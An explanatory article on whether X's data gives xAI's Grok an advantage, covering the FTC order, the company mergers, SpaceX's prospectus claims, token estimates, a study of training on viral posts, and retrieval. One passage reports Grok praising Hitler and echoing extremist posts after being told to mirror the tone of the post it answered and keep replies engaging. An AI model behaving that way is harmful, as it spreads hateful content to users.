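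Senators Ed Markey, Richard Blumenthal and Ron Wyden made a similar case in a letter of 22 July (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They put X's compliance costs at about $4.25 million a year, a small sum for a company that Musk bought for $44 billion. They also argued that xAI needed more scrutiny because people had made sexualised images with Grok. The California Business & Consumer Services Agency (2026) warned that ending the order would look like "another politically motivated pardon" for allies of the Trump administration.

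If the order ended, X's training on public posts would change little, since the order barely covers them. Grok conversations and direct messages would lose more protection. X would no longer have to write a privacy review before using them in new ways or submit to outside assessments, and the FTC would have to bring a new case before it could penalize X for breaking a promise. The FTC (2026) took comments until 2 July and said its commissioners would then vote. It had two commissioners when X filed, and one of them, chairman Andrew Ferguson, had opposed the Rytr order.

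## Did the mergers give Grok an advantage through X data?

xAI bought X on 28 March 2025, in an exchange of shares that valued X at $33 billion after its debts. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI on 2 February 2026 and listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange that June. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) set a maximum price of $162 a share. xAI's legal name is now X.AI Holdings LLC, and it operates as SpaceXAI.

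xAI already had X's data as X's "service provider" before the first merger, though Musk presented the deal as a step to "combine the data, models, compute, distribution and talent" of the two companies. Musk also controlled both companies. SpaceX accounts for both mergers as deals between companies "under common control" in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft of its prospectus for investors.

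The first merger made xAI's access to X posts more secure. Until March 2025, X had its own investors and lenders, and a new owner could have ended that access or charged xAI for it. Since then, the same company has made Grok and decided who may train on posts, so it benefits when rivals can't use them. Ten weeks after the merger, X barred outside developers from training large models on posts, though it would struggle to stop scrapers.

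Musk didn't need a merger to cut off a rival's access to Twitter's data. In December 2022, before he founded xAI, he wrote that he had paused OpenAI's access to Twitter's database for training.

The mergers gave xAI no new rights over users' posts. X's licence and opt-out stayed in place, and under the GDPR two companies with the same owner still need a legal basis to share personal data. The Irish regulator opened its inquiry into Grok's training two weeks after xAI bought X.

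### SpaceX's case to investors

SpaceX describes X as a "foundational distribution and data engine" for its AI business. It reports about 550 million monthly users of X and Grok combined in March 2026, of whom about 117 million used Grok's AI features. It says X gives Grok "proprietary access" to about 350 million posts a day. It also says it believes its computing power and the "massive dataset available to us through X" have produced industry-leading performance.

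SpaceX's count of daily posts includes replies, reposts and people's exchanges with Grok, and the company says some of the posts may come from AI. If one person posts a flood warning and 600 others repost it, the count rises by 601, but Grok gets only one new piece of text to learn from. Social Media Today doubted that X data is a selling point, because some people believe bots and political influence operations dominate the platform.

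SpaceX also licenses X data to other companies. Its income from this grew by $88 million in 2025 and was $12 million higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Twitter's licensing income was about half a billion dollars in 2021, according to Techdirt's *SpaceX's IPO Filing Shows Elon's Twitter 'Business Genius' Was A Fantasy* (2026), a hostile reading of the filing. None of these figures gives a price for training on posts, because X's standard contract for large customers forbids such training. Any payment from xAI to X would normally cancel out in the group's accounts.

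Reuters reported in February 2024 that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year to train on its posts. At that price, a year's licence for X's posts would cost less than 0.5% of the $12.7 billion that SpaceX says its AI business put into data centres and other capital projects in 2025. The comparison is rough because Reddit's discussions are longer and sorted by topic, and Google's licence isn't exclusive. Keeping X's posts from every rival could be worth more to xAI than one licence, but X gives up whatever those rivals would have paid.

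SpaceX warns investors in its prospectus that data protection law "may restrict or adversely affect" Grok's development and training. It also says that Grok's development could suffer if people post less or worse material on X, and that some competitors have "greater access to data". Companies list many risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings are not forecasts. But the warning about competitors fits poorly with the claim that X gives Grok a data advantage.

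### How much text X could supply

SpaceX's count of 350 million posts a day allows a rough estimate of how much text users post on X. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) used a collection of posts from 2021 to 2023 with a median length of 30 tokens. At that length, X's posts would total 10.5 billion tokens a day, or about 3.8 trillion a year.

A year of X text would equal a quarter of the roughly 15 trillion tokens Meta used to train its Llama 3 models, and roughly a tenth of the 36 trillion or so Alibaba used for its Qwen3 models. xAI reported more than 10 trillion tokens for Grok 4.5, but that is the top band on the EU's disclosure form, so the true total may be much higher. X also holds posts going back to 2006.

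The estimate could be too low or too high. A median understates the average when a few posts are very long, and X has allowed much longer posts since 2023. But the count also includes posts by people who have opted out, and reposts, which AI companies usually remove because a model learns little from repeated text.

The amount of text is much smaller if xAI wants posts long enough to develop a thought. In the collection that Xing and colleagues used, only about 1% of posts were longer than 100 tokens. If that share still held, X would receive 3.5 million such posts a day, or at least 130 billion tokens a year. That would be little more than 1% of a 10-trillion-token training set.

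xAI may not use most of what X could supply. X told the Irish court that training had drawn on only a tiny share of European posts, and xAI's list of sources for Grok 4.5 does not reveal how much of each went in.

### Do posts make good training text?

Xing and colleagues tested whether training on popular, shallow posts makes a language model worse. They took a million public posts and defined junk in two ways. The engagement definition counted a post as junk if it had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. The comparison posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. The content definition relied on an OpenAI model, which marked conspiracy theories, exaggerated claims and clickbait as junk. Its labels agreed with those of three graduate students 76% of the time.

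The researchers then gave four small open models extra pre-training on junk posts, comparison posts or a mixture, and briefly trained them to follow instructions. The table shows the results for one of them, Llama 3 8B, using the engagement definition. In the reasoning test, the model answers school science questions step by step. In the long-text test, it must pick out the most common words in a long list.

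| Extra training | Reasoning score | Long-text score |
|---|---|---|
| No X posts | 77.2 | 91.8 |
| Comparison posts only | 72.1 | 83.7 |
| 20% junk | 71.2 | 83.3 |
| 50% junk | 69.3 | 61.8 |
| 80% junk | 64.1 | 62.7 |
| Junk only | 57.2 | 52.3 |

The model trained only on junk scored 15 points lower in reasoning and 31 points lower on the long-text test than the model trained only on comparison posts. Most of its reasoning errors came from answering without working through the problem. It also became more likely to follow harmful instructions. Even after instruction training on nearly five times as many tokens as the junk, its reasoning score stayed about 17 points below the original model's.

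The model got worse at handling long texts partly because it had just been trained on nothing but very short posts. But length doesn't explain the whole result, because the reasoning score still fell by nearly 17 points when the researchers selected posts by popularity alone.

The rows near the top of the table matter more for Grok, because no company would train a model on viral posts alone. With 20% junk in the mixture, the model scored only about one point lower in reasoning than it did when trained on just the long, ignored posts. But training on those posts still left its score five points lower than training on no X posts. When junk was defined by content, the better posts left the reasoning score almost unchanged.

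The experiment is weak evidence about Grok. Its largest model had 8 billion weights, while SpaceX expects its next models to have trillions. The experiment also used only about 1.2 million tokens of each kind of post, which is roughly what X takes in every ten seconds at the rate estimated above. The researchers trained finished models on these posts in one block, whereas xAI can mix posts with books, code and web pages from the start of training. The posts used in the experiment also predate X's longer formats.

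xAI could also filter out the junk, and X's records of likes and reposts would help it do so. But filtering by engagement would remove some useful posts. "Harbour road flooded, avoid" has fewer than 30 tokens, and with 600 reposts it would count as junk, although it is just what a driver in Cork needs to know that evening.

### Fresh posts help Grok through retrieval

A flood warning posted on X is more useful to Grok in search than in training, because the flood will have ended months before xAI releases a model trained on the post. Most of SpaceX's case for X data rests on search. It says X gives Grok "freshness, relevance, and contextual awareness" and keeps its answers up to date. Those benefits come from retrieval, and xAI could keep them even if it never trained on another post. Training on recent posts can still teach a model new slang and names, but that knowledge starts to go out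 of date as soon as training ends.

X's control over access is also likely to matter most for retrieval. Rival chatbots can search the web and read a newspaper's report of the flood, but that report may appear an hour after the first post. To search X directly at scale, a rival needs approval from X, whose owner now sells a competing chatbot. This advantage is plausible for questions about breaking news, sport and online arguments, but much smaller for questions about chemistry or a tax form.

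Fast access to posts also exposes Grok to whatever people write. On 8 July 2025, Grok's account on X praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in replies to users. xAI apologised four days later and blamed a change in the code that fed instructions and posts to the bot. It said this code was separate from the language model. For 16 hours, Grok had been running on outdated instructions to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and keep its replies engaging. According to xAI, this led Grok to echo extremist views from posts in the same thread.

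According to xAI, X posts caused the harmful replies as context for Grok's answers, not as training data. xAI had just launched Grok 4 and had good reason to blame a few lines of instructions. Its account also does not explain why the model followed extremist posts so readily, which may depend partly on how xAI trained it. Still, the speed of the change supports xAI's explanation, since a model's weights do not change from one day to the next unless someone installs a new version.

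A few days later, xAI described a related fault in Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, the model searched the internet, found jokes about Grok's bad output in the earlier episode, and answered "MechaHitler".

### What benchmark scores can reveal

Grok has scored well on standard tests. SpaceX says Grok reached the level of the leading models on GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-written science questions, within two years of its first release, and that this was faster than other developers reported. Independent results from that period support the claim about its level. In July 2025 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave Grok 4 an overall score of 73, compared with 70 for both OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64 for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus. Grok 4 also set a record of 88% on GPQA Diamond, four points above the previous best.

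That lead did not last. By late 2026 the strongest public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, none of which has announced a licence to train on X posts. Meta trains on public posts from Facebook and Instagram, both much larger than X, and its models have not led the field either. A large supply of social media posts is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a leading model.

The scores can't show how much X posts helped or hurt Grok, because too much else changed at the same time. According to X, xAI pre-trained Grok-1 without X posts. xAI later used them, but SpaceX's research spending on AI also rose from $1.2 billion in 2024 to $5.1 billion in 2025, mostly for chips and computing. A better score could come from the extra computing power, improved methods or other data. GPQA Diamond is also a poor test of the effect, since few people post on X about the graduate-level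 chemistry it covers.

A fair test would compare two models that xAI had trained in the same way, one with X posts and one without. It would need questions about slang, public opinion and recent events, where posts are most likely to help. Search would have to be off for both models, because looking up answers could hide any difference between them.

### Why look for data elsewhere?

In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that SpaceX had discussed buying customer and operational records from failed or struggling startups to train its AI models. Constantin (2026) writes in *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* that the talks were informal and might not lead to a deal. She calls the idea a change of direction for xAI, which had trained Grok on X posts and the work of in-house specialists known as AI tutors.

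The precedent for such a purchase was Google's $10 million offer for the records of Spirit, a collapsed airline, though another bidder later topped it. Spirit's archive held 100 million emails and 500 million messages from Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat program, so Google offered about 1.7 cents per message. Reddit said when it went public that it held about 17 billion posts and comments, so Google's reported annual payment to Reddit works out to roughly a third of a cent per item. The items and the terms of the deals differ, including in the length of the items, but Google seems to have been willing to pay more for a record of people at work than for a public comment.

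Such records contain the steps people take to complete a task, which X mostly lacks. In an airline's emails, a customer complains, an employee checks the booking, a manager approves a refund and someone confirms the payment. A model meant to handle refunds can learn from the whole sequence, whereas posts on X would usually include only the complaint.

xAI has a clear use for that kind of material. SpaceX is developing Macrohard, a system of AI agents meant to carry out a company's digital work, and has partnered with Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, to improve Grok and possibly build joint models for coding and office work. The startup talks suggest that X posts are not enough for these products. They do not suggest that posts are useless, because Google wanted Spirit's records despite having a search engine and YouTube to draw on.
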